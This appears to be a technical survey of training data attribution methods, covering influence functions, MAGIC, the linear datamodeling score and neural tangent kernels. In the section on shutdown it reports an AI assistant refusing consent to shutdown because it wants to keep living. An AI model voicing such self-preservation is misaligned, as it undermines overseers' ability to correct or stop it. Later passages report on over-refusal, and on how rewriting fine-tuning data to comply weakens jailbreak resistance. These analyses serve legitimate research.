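For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used a series of approximations to apply the method at this size. The largest model previously studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters.

They began by replacing H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian,

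G = E[JᵀH_y J]

where J contains the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, H_y is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs, and E is an average over the data. G keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network as linear in its parameters. For the usual losses it never has negative curvature, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible. For example, let a network's output be w², the target 1 and the loss ½(w² − 1)². At w = 0.5 the true second derivative is −0.5, while the Gauss-Newton value is (2w)² = 1. Influence functions with G and damping are the first-order approximation of the PBRF.

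The standard way to multiply a vector by the inverse of G + λI is LiSSA, an iterative algorithm. It often needs thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start over for every new output of interest. K-FAC avoids the iteration by ignoring the curvature between layers and assuming that a layer's incoming activations are independent of the gradients at its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block of G has 4 million rows and 1.6 × 10¹³ entries. K-FAC replaces it with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, which are easy to invert and have 17 million entries in total.

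EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one from actual gradients. In the example, this adds 4 million numbers. The correction matters in principle for transformers, because the gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens, and K-FAC's factors treat the tokens as unrelated. The benefit may be small in practice. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear improvement from it when tracing the training data of GPT-2-type models, and used plain K-FAC.

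This left the gradients of the training sequences. Computing all of them would take as much computation as the original training. Grosse and colleagues sometimes used a keyword search to pick 10,000 candidates, but this favors sequences that share words with the query. Otherwise they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, a fraction of the data, and compared each gradient with many queries at once. They also included only the MLP parameters and treated attention as fixed.

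### What the 2023 study validated

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF in small networks and in an 810-million-parameter language model. For the language model, they estimated the influence of 500 training sequences on each of several answers and approximated the PBRF with many optimization steps. EK-FAC's estimates correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did and took far less time to compute when there were several queries. Both methods did better than plain gradient similarity, so including the curvature improved the estimates.

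This comparison checks the calculation, mainly for derivative error and finite-step error. Grosse and colleagues say they didn't test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand. They expect the method to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits or the reorganization of the model's representations. They also didn't compare their estimates with the PBRF for the 52-billion-parameter model, which produced their most striking examples. They set λ in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature, so λ contributes more to the denominator than the data do in every direction whose curvature is below λ.

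### A wish to avoid being shut down

In one of the queries Grosse and colleagues studied, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning and wanted to continue. This response could come from copied text, from playing a familiar character, or from something closer to a goal. The researchers hoped that the most influential training sequences would help distinguish between such explanations.

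The top sequences for the 810-million-parameter model shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but had little to do with its subject. They included passages about Anglican churches and a coalition government. The top sequences for the 52-billion-parameter model shared few words with the answer but had related themes. One was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal doesn't want its crew to leave, and another described a man close to death in a desert. From this and similar queries, the paper concludes that role-playing comes mainly from imitating examples or descriptions of such behavior in the training data, rather than from sophisticated planning.

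The answers seem to draw on many sequences, each with a small effect. An influence of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no sequence reached that level, and few exceeded 0.1.

The conclusion about imitation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A model that had learned to pursue its own survival might well have learned the relevant concepts from the same stories, and a list of influential texts doesn't show what computation the model learned from them. A text can also score highly because it shares some other feature with the query. In controlled tests on much smaller models, Sindlinger and colleagues found that influential examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact being traced.

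The study also examined pretrained models, while the answer came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the results as showing how such a response became available to the model before fine-tuning, not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it.

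## Testing influence estimates by retraining

Removing one example from a large training set usually changes a model too little to distinguish from the variation between training runs. Basu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment had this problem. Researchers now usually test influence estimates by removing many examples at once and retraining, and they repeat this with many different sets of examples.

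### The linear datamodeling score

The standard measure in these tests is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one query, such as the loss on a particular test image, researchers calculate it in four steps.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
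4. Take the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs.

They then average this correlation over many queries. For example, if the predicted losses for four subsets are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the retrained models have losses of 10, 30, 20 and 40, the correlation is 0.8. The score depends only on rank order, so a high LDS doesn't show that the predicted magnitudes are accurate. It also tests predictions only on random subsets, whereas a developer who filters out every document on a subject removes a group of closely related examples.

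### How training noise limits the score

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the data differ. The output after retraining on a subset is therefore the average output for that subset plus noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this noise lowers the LDS. Let λ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the average output across subsets, and let R be the number of runs that researchers average for each subset. For an ordinary correlation,

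measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for an image classifier and two language models. With those values, the formula gives the highest correlation that a perfect prediction of the average output could reach:

| Model and data | λ | Limit with one run per subset | Limit with five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
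| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

An LDS of 0.4 could therefore mean a poor estimate in one experiment and a fairly good one in another. Vary and colleagues measure the noise and correct for it. Suppose each subset gets two runs, the variance of the two-run averages across subsets is 10, and the variance between runs on the same subset is 8. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 4, so the other 6 comes from the data, and the measured correlation is too low by a factor of √(10/6), or 1.29. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two runs per subset left less bias than averaging 20 runs without it. It could also reproduce the usual five-run score with between a fifth and a half of the retraining.

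Correcting the score doesn't make an individual run easier to predict. The expected squared error of a prediction is its squared distance from the average output plus the variance of the output between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this variance irreducible because no method that predicts from the dataset alone can remove it.

The influence scores also vary, because researchers compute them from particular trained models. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) changed only the random initialization and found that every method it tested was extremely sensitive to that change. In *f-INE* (2025), shuffling the data had a similar effect. One training example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

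A change that matters for safety can also leave the average the same. Suppose every training run produces a model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests. If removing some examples made half of the runs produce models that refuse 100% and the other half produce models that refuse 80%, the mean would still be 90%. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates how a removal changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the mean prediction most, but removing a different one changed the distribution most. The second removal shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain.

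### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid training noise by asking how a particular model would have turned out if its training data had been different but its initialization and data order had stayed the same. The output then depends only on the weights given to the training examples. Their method, MAGIC, computes the gradient of the output with respect to those weights by differentiating through every step of training.

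The five numbers from the earlier example, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, show how this works. Suppose θ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the 10 has weight w. Each training step changes θ to

θ − 0.1·(4θ + w(θ − 10))

After one step θ is w, and after two steps it is 1.6w − 0.1w². At w = 1, the slope of the second expression is 1.4, so the linear estimate of the change from removing the 10 is −1.4, while the true change is −1.5. Unlike the standard influence formula, this calculation doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. With more steps the slope approaches 1.6, the value that formula gives. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions for neural networks similarly approximate the derivative through a long enough training run, under certain assumptions that don't include convexity.

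For a large network, MAGIC starts with the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters and works backward through the training run. At each step, it reloads the training state and data batch and calculates how much each example's weight affected the loss through that step. It then adds up the results across steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by retraining with random subsets of the data removed. They compared it with two earlier methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, the second of which linearizes the network around its final parameters. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 when they removed 1% of the data, while the earlier methods reached only 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the absolute losses accurately, whereas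 the other two methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

MAGIC is also a first-order approximation, so its success shows that a linear estimate was accurate enough for small removals in these training runs, and that earlier methods failed for other reasons. Two likely reasons are that they only approximated the derivative (derivative error) and that training is random, since an estimate of average behavior can't predict how one particular model will differ from the average.

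The comparison doesn't separate the two sources. Vary and colleagues estimate that even a perfect prediction of the average would correlate at only about 0.48 with single runs of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. That estimate comes from runs with different random seeds, so it is only a rough guide to Ilyas and Engstrom's test, which used a fixed seed. But it suggests noise could account for a large part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96.

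Linear estimates become less accurate as more data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the LDS was lower when they removed 20% of the data, which they attribute to curvature. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) measured this decline on another ResNet-9, where MAGIC's LDS fell from 0.91 when 1% of the data was removed to 0.78 at 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both removal sizes. This may be because the fine-tuning was short and used a very low learning rate, so the parameters could move only a little.

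Even an exact slope may not reflect what an example contributed. In the earlier model that predicts ax₁ + bx₂, if training runs long enough, any positive weight on the second example leads to the same final parameters, so MAGIC's slope would also be close to zero.

### What MAGIC requires

MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights changes the slope only slightly. If raising a weight by 0.01 changes the output by 0.02, raising it by 0.02 should change the output by about 0.04. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Developers can often make them smooth, but this may take some work. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the optimizer, which kept the slopes from becoming extremely large.

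A simpler solution is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The estimates then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps. The method also has to reproduce each step of training, so an outside researcher who has only the finished model can't use it.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it needs a separate replay calculation for each query. For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, while EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs hardly grows. Most researchers would not have the computing resources for even one replay of a language model that took months to train.

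Chen and colleagues reduce the number of replays by measuring combinations of queries. Suppose that three training examples have influences of 2, 0 and 1 on one query and 0, 3 and 1 on another. A replay of the sum of the two queries gives 2, 3 and 2. Chen and colleagues choose a limited set of such combinations and approximate each query's scores from them, which takes one extra forward calculation through training per replay. They tested a version called SPELL, designed to maximize the LDS, on 500 queries with 1% of the data removed:

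| Replays | LDS, ResNet-9 | LDS, language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL outperformed the other ways of using the same number of replays, but it lost most of its accuracy with a tenth as many. A second version, MAGE, minimizes the total error of all the scores instead. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 500 replays, its total error was 0.45%, but its average error per query was 45%. The queries vary enormously in their sensitivity to the training data, and a quarter of them dominated the total. MAGE estimated these almost exactly but gave little information about the least sensitive ones. A researcher with 500 questions about a model's behavior should therefore check the accuracy for each question separately.

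### Why group effects aren't sums

The LDS and all these methods predict the effect of removing a group by adding up individual scores. The sum can be wrong even if every individual score is correct. For example, the mean of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 is 4. Removing both tens lowers the mean to 0, a change of −4. The influence estimate for each ten is −(10 − 4)/5 = −1.2, so the summed estimate is −2.4. Removing one ten changes the mean by −1.5, so even the exact individual effects add up to only −3.

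Removing one ten increases the other's effect on the mean, because the mean is then taken over fewer numbers. Removing both lowers the curvature of the loss from 1 to 0.6, and dividing the summed estimate of −2.4 by 0.6 gives the exact change of −4.

Redundant examples cause a larger error. If either of two documents is enough to teach a model a dangerous fact, removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both erases the fact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different joint effects can also produce identical individual scores. Suppose a second model learns the fact only if it sees both documents. One common method scores a document by averaging what it adds over every order in which the documents could be added. Each document then scores 0.5 for both models, although removing one would affect only the second model.

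Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, tested whether the variance of influence scores within a group of training examples predicts the error in the group's estimated influence. A group's scores can sum to nearly zero because each example has almost no influence or because large influences cancel, and they expected the second kind of group to be harder to estimate. For each of three image classifiers, they drew 100 random groups, each containing 1% of the training data. Groups with higher variance tended to have larger errors in all three classifiers.

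Low variance doesn't guarantee a small error, though. The two tens have identical scores, so their variance is zero, but the summed estimate misses 40% of the true change. Choi and colleagues also say that their measure alone doesn't limit the error.

Choi and colleagues also improved the estimates by rescaling each group's summed estimate to account for the curvature lost with the removed examples. This raised the share of variation explained (R²) for all three models. Splitting each group into two clusters and rescaling each cluster's contribution separately raised R² further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet-9 with 1% removed. These scores are high partly because they compared the estimates with the PBRF, which starts from the trained model and penalizes departures from it. They didn't test whether the correction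 brings the estimates closer to full retraining.

### Removing a grammar rule or a fact

An LDS experiment tests whether influence scores predict an output, but not whether the model learned something from the highest-scoring texts. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, found every sentence they could that contained it, and trained one GPT-2-type model with those sentences and one without. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the full model had evidently learned those answers from the removed sentences. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each question came from the removed set.

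The grammar questions were pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. With the largest training set, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set when the test sentences contained "there are", as in "There are few cars". The highest share was 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, it was 35% for a model trained on a mixed collection of texts and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

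They compared these results with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. BM25 found the removed sentences 100% of the time for reflexive pronouns, probably because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun. It matched the best influence method on one other pattern and did worse on everything else, including facts. When a single word identifies the relevant texts, a keyword search may be faster and more accurate than influence functions.

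Many of the influential sentences outside the removed set were still related to the question. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, has no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Some of these sentences may have helped, and others may have scored highly just because they shared a name with the question. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain without them, so we can't tell which ones helped.

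Filtering also failed to erase most facts. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the training data fell by less than four percentage points, so the results cover only 52 facts for one model and 261 for the other. The models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each with a single random seed.

### Removing indirect evidence

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena in transformers with 67 million parameters that they trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they ranked the sentences by an EK-FAC influence score and set aside those that contained the phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained the model with the same initialization and data order. For comparison, they also removed equally large groups chosen by BM25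 or at random, with the random sentences matched for length and word frequency.

They trained 270 models in this way, based on five original models with different initializations. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3.2 to 44.4. The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3.

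Removing the BM25 sentences did less damage than removing the influential ones, so shared words don't explain the result. The influential sentences more often contained part of the grammatical structure in question. This supports a more favorable reading of Sindlinger and colleagues' results, that some influential sentences outside the removed set helped teach the pattern. The texts that matter most for learning a behavior aren't necessarily the ones that contain it.

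EK-FAC did so well here, despite its low LDS in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, because Dai and colleagues set an easier task. It only had to find a group of 60,000 sentences that mattered more than average, and errors in individual scores partly cancel in such a large group. Dai and colleagues also measured the effect on hundreds of test sentences at once. In an LDS test, the method must correctly rank many random subsets by their effects on a single query, and those effects may be almost the same.

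Dai and colleagues didn't test whether the scores predict how much a removal will reduce accuracy. The largest drops in accuracy were mostly for phenomena that the models had barely learned. A 67-million-parameter model is also tiny by current standards, and Grosse and colleagues found that influential texts share fewer words with the query in larger models. Repeating the experiment with larger models would take hundreds of large training runs.

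### Rewriting influential examples

A developer who finds the training examples behind an unwanted behavior could delete or rewrite them. Luo, Wang and colleagues compared these options in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) for abstention, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to score each fine-tuning example by its influence on abstention. They then took 2.5% of the examples from the top or bottom of the ranking and either deleted them, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses while keeping the questions.

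Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of deleting training examples or doubling their weight. When Luo and colleagues made these changes, the effects on abstention were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the examples worked much better. Abstention rose when the new responses declined to answer and fell when they attempted an answer, and both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

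The influence formula helps explain why deleting an example and rewriting it can have different effects. Suppose an example's original response has an influence of −1 on abstention, and a rewritten response to the same question would have an influence of +9. To first order, deleting the example raises abstention by 1 unit, while rewriting it raises abstention by 10, because rewriting removes the −1 and adds the +9. The original score includes only the −1, so it can't predict the size of the rewriting effect, and using it for that purpose would be a target mismatch.

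The scores can still help identify which examples to rewrite. The highest- and lowest-ranked examples were more often about unanswerable questions, where the choice of response matters most for abstention. Luo and colleagues also selected examples by how strongly the model's activations represented unanswerability. This worked about as well as using the scores for reducing abstention but much less well for increasing it, probably because many of the selected examples already had responses that declined to answer.

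Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The first two benchmarks below test whether the model handles harmful requests safely, and they use the third, XSTest, to detect refusals of harmless requests. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
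| Rewrite top-ranked examples to refuse | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to refuse | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite top-ranked examples to comply | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
| Double the weight of top-ranked examples | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Delete bottom-ranked examples | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |

According to the influence estimates, the changes in the last two rows should have strengthened refusal, but both safety scores fell slightly. Rewriting the top-ranked examples to refuse improved both scores, though only a little on HarmBench, and halved the XSTest score. Luo and colleagues interpret the XSTest drop as over-refusal. The evidence for this is mixed. Rewriting the examples to comply lowered the XSTest score just as much, and rewriting them to refuse improved the score on another set of harmless prompts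 from 0.644 to 0.764.

Rewriting examples to comply harmed the model far more than rewriting them to refuse helped it. On the WildJailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the top-ranked ones, so an attacker who could alter 2.5% of the fine-tuning data would gain little from using influence scores to choose the examples.

Luo and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both deleted examples on the basis of EK-FAC scores, but only Dai and colleagues found a clear effect. This may be because Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned model may already have learned to abstain or refuse during pretraining. Deleting a few fine-tuning examples doesn't undo that, and the remaining examples may train the same behavior. The EK-FAC scores could also be worse for fine-tuning, as they were in Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma-2B. Repeating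 the deletions with MAGIC's scores would help separate these explanations, because MAGIC removes most of the derivative error but doesn't change the effect of deleting a redundant example.

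## Neural tangent models of training and fine-tuning

A neural tangent model is used to predict the result of training, whereas influence functions and MAGIC estimate how a small change to the training data would have altered a finished model. The neural tangent model replaces the network with a function that is linear in the parameters, and a formula gives the result of training that function. The formula is accurate for the real network only if training moves the parameters so little that the network's gradients with respect to them hardly change.

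### Training as kernel regression

Let θ₀ be the parameters at the start of training or fine-tuning. The linearized network is

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where x is an input and ∇f lists the slopes of the output with respect to the parameters. This function is linear in θ but not in x, because the gradient can depend on the input in a complicated way.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares two inputs by taking the dot product of their gradients:

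K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

Suppose gradient descent takes one step on a training example x′ with learning rate η. The parameters change by −ηχ∇f(x′), where χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x′. To first order, the output on another input x then changes by −ηχK(x, x′). The kernel therefore measures how much training on one example affects the output on another.

In the linearized network the gradients never change, so the same kernel applies at every step. If the loss is the squared error and training continues in small steps until the network fits all n examples, the result is

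f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the output before training, X is the set of training inputs and Y is the set of targets. This is kernel regression. It takes no training run, but it does take a gradient for every example and the inverse of an n × n matrix.

### A network with two parameters

The network f = ab has two parameters and no input. At a = b = 1, its output is 1, its slope in each parameter is 1, and its neural tangent kernel, a² + b², is 2. Linearized training holds these slopes fixed, so to reach a target of 1.1 it raises each parameter by 0.05, which gives a true output of 1.05² = 1.1025. The error is much larger for a target of 4, where it raises each parameter by 1.5 and the true output is 2.5² = 6.25. Exact training recomputes the slopes as they grow, so it stops at a = b = 2, where the kernel is 8.

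| Target | True output at the linearized solution | Kernel after exact training | Parameter change in exact training | f_lin at the exactly trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1025 | 2.2 | 5% | 1.098 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4 | 41% | 1.83 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 8 | 100% | 3 |

### Infinite width and lazy training

Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018 and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The proof assumes suitably scaled random initialization and gradient descent with a very small learning rate. Under those conditions, training the network is equivalent to kernel regression.

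A wider version of the two-parameter network shows why width helps. Take n pairs of parameters and let

f = (s₁a₁b₁ + … + sₙaₙbₙ)/√n

where half of the signs s are +1 and half are −1, and every parameter starts at 1. The output starts at 0 and the kernel at 2. If gradient descent moves the output to y in tiny steps, the kernel ends at 2√(1 + y²/n). For y = 3, that is 4.69 with two pairs, 2.09 with 100 pairs and 2.0009 with 10,000. With more parameters, each one has to move less to produce the same change in the output, so the slopes change less too.

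Researchers call training lazy when the parameters move so little that the gradients, and therefore the kernel, stay nearly constant. Infinite width can produce lazy training. A finite network can also train lazily if its output is multiplied by a large constant and starts near zero, because a tiny change in the parameters is then enough to fit the data.

### Why fine-tuning may be lazy when pretraining isn't

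If the kernel is constant, training never improves the network's measure of which inputs are similar. In a network with random parameters, that measure comes from the architecture and the random numbers. Pretraining is useful largely because it builds features, and building features changes the gradients. In f = ab, a can represent the strength of a feature and b its weight in the output. The slope with respect to b is a, so strengthening the feature changes the kernel.

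Fine-tuning starts after the model has learned its features, and the kernel at the pretrained parameters (the empirical NTK) already reflects them. If the model can nearly do the new task, χ is small and the parameters don't need to change much. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) proved that fine-tuning becomes lazy as width grows if an infinitely wide pretrained model, given a suitable prompt, would already solve the task perfectly. Nobody can check that condition directly. They suggest comparing χ in two pretrained models of different widths, since it should be smaller in the wider one, but this result wouldn't guarantee that the condition holds.

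Training the final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network can also keep the features from changing. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) splits the kernel into one part that comes from the existing features and another that comes from changing them. The second part grows with the square of the size of the final layer's weights, while the change in the features grows only in proportion to it. When the weights are twice as large, the features therefore need to change only half as much to have the same effect on the logits. Training the final layer first makes its weights larger and leaves less error for full fine-tuning to correct.

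### Measuring whether a run is lazy

Three measurements bear on whether a particular run was lazy.

- Kernel change compares the kernel on a fixed set of inputs before and after training.
- Parameter distance is the length of θ − θ₀, often as a share of the length of θ₀. It takes the least computation, but it doesn't tell us how quickly the slopes change along the way.
- Output agreement compares the real network with the linearized one. A researcher can put the trained parameters into f_lin, or train the linearized network separately and compare the two results.

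After the separate training run, the real and linearized networks need to be compared on new inputs. They may agree on the training data only because both fit the same labels. In the example with a target of 4, both output 4, although the real network's parameter is 2 and the linearized network's is 2.5.

### Fourteen language tasks

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million parameters that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks. They used 16 or 64 examples per class and compared the results with kernel regression. On 12 of the tasks, kernel regression consistently performed at least 90% as well as fine-tuning. On eight of those 12, fine-tuning also passed their tests for laziness. In sentiment classification on SST-2, for example, kernel regression was 88.3% accurate with 16 examples per class, and fine-tuning was 89.0% accurate.

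Kernel regression came much closer to matching fine-tuning when the model was given a prompt. On tasks where the gap was only 3 percentage points with a prompt, it reached 16 points without one. A prompt lets the model classify a review by filling the blank in "This is ___" with "great" or "terrible", which resembles its pretraining, whereas classifying without a prompt requires a new final layer.

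Kernel regression failed most clearly on TREC, where the model classifies questions by type. With 16 examples per class, it scored 56.0%, while fine-tuning scored 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues blame the prompt, which was just a colon. They also blame awkward prompts for the failures on MNLI and SNLI, two tasks about whether one sentence implies another, where the word "Maybe" between the two sentences made the prompts ungrammatical. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

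Malladi and colleagues set loose thresholds for laziness. The linearized network, evaluated at the fine-tuned parameters, had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative distance between the kernels had to be below 2. Suppose we apply both tests directly to f = ab with a target of 2.9. The kernel rises from 2 to 5.8, a relative change of 1.9, and the linearized network recovers 74% of the change in the output. The run passes both tests, but the solution from linearized training would give a true output of 3.8 instead of 2.9. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

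The tests can also give different results for the same task. In all five samples of the data, MNLI and SNLI passed the kernel test but failed the output test with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent.

### Why similar accuracy isn't enough

Kernel regression did well on AG News, a dataset for classifying news stories by topic, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer wasn't lazy on that task. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the learning rate was the reason. The model could probably have learned the task with tiny steps, but larger ones gave the best results. Kernel regression matched the accuracy of fine-tuning because the pretrained gradients contain enough information to solve the task, whether or not fine-tuning uses them as kernel regression does.

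Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of the test examples. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task is also weak evidence of how a model behaves on the prompts that matter for safety, which usually come from outside that task.

The right kernel also depends on the optimizer. Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient, so the standard kernel is wrong for it even when training is lazy, and using that kernel to predict an Adam run would be a derivative error. Malladi and colleagues derived a replacement for the early part of training, ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)).

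### Imposing linearity with a penalty

Malladi and colleagues looked for linearity in ordinary fine-tuning. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues impose it by adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. For squared error, if the slopes are bounded near the starting point, they prove that the parameters can move at most

C(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

after training time t, where C depends on the initial error and the steepest slope. With a penalty, this limit never exceeds C/λ. Without one, it grows as Ct.

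They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added parameters. The results for SST-2 show that a shorter distance doesn't always mean a better linear approximation:

| Penalty λ | Parameter distance | Gap between real and linearized outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
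| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

At λ = 1, the parameters moved about a fifth as far as they did without a penalty, but the outputs were further from the linearized outputs. Only the stronger penalties brought the two closer together, and the strongest lowered accuracy by more than two points. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, a penalty of 10 reduced the gap between them from 1.47 to 1.12 with almost no loss of accuracy.

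A penalty rules out solutions far from the starting parameters. In f = ab, keeping both parameters below 1.1 would keep the kernel below 2.42, but it would also keep the output below 1.21, so the network could never reach a target of 4. SST-2 and CoLA evidently had good solutions near the starting parameters. The results describe penalized runs, so a developer who fine-tunes without the penalty can't rely on them.

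Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to predict how well fine-tuning would work. Before training, they computed the kernel on 32 examples and took the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, after adding a small constant to both. They compared this ratio with accuracy for four sets of parameters, each fine-tuned on the same four datasets. For three of the sets, datasets with lower ratios always had higher accuracy. For the fourth, Yelp reviews had a lower ratio than IMDb reviews but also lower accuracy. In one test on Yelp, computing the kernel took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. But the comparison covered only four datasets, which differ in many other ways. Within a single dataset, the ratio did poorly at predicting which layers to train.

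### Kernel measurements on LLaMA-3-8B

The largest model with such measurements here is LLaMA-3-8B. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) fine-tuned it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On average, no group of parameters moved by more than 1.1% of its original size. They also computed a kernel before and after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the two matrices (their alignment) was between 0.95 and 0.99 on BoolQ and between 0.92 and 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Nearly all of the change on ARC-Challenge came in the first of four epochs.

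These figures suggest that fine-tuning left the model's representations mostly intact, but they don't establish that the fine-tuning was lazy. Kowsher and Chen built this kernel from the model's hidden states, not from its parameter gradients. It equals the NTK only when a final linear layer is the only part of the model that learns. In the runs with kernel measurements, they also trained through just 100 token positions per sequence.

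High alignment can also hide large changes. Multiplying every entry of a kernel by four leaves the alignment at exactly 1, so this measure would miss the whole change in f = ab. Or suppose two examples have a kernel with 10 on the diagonal, and the entry between them falls from 9 to 7. The alignment is still 0.99, but the speed at which linearized training learns to tell the two examples apart depends on the difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries, which has tripled from 1 to 3.

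Kowsher and Chen use the theory to suggest which token positions to train on, without claiming that training is exactly lazy. They then test the suggestions with real fine-tuning, where training on a small subset of positions usually matched or beat training on all of them. This is good evidence for their method, whether or not the kernel stays constant.

### Tracing outputs to data with a linearized model

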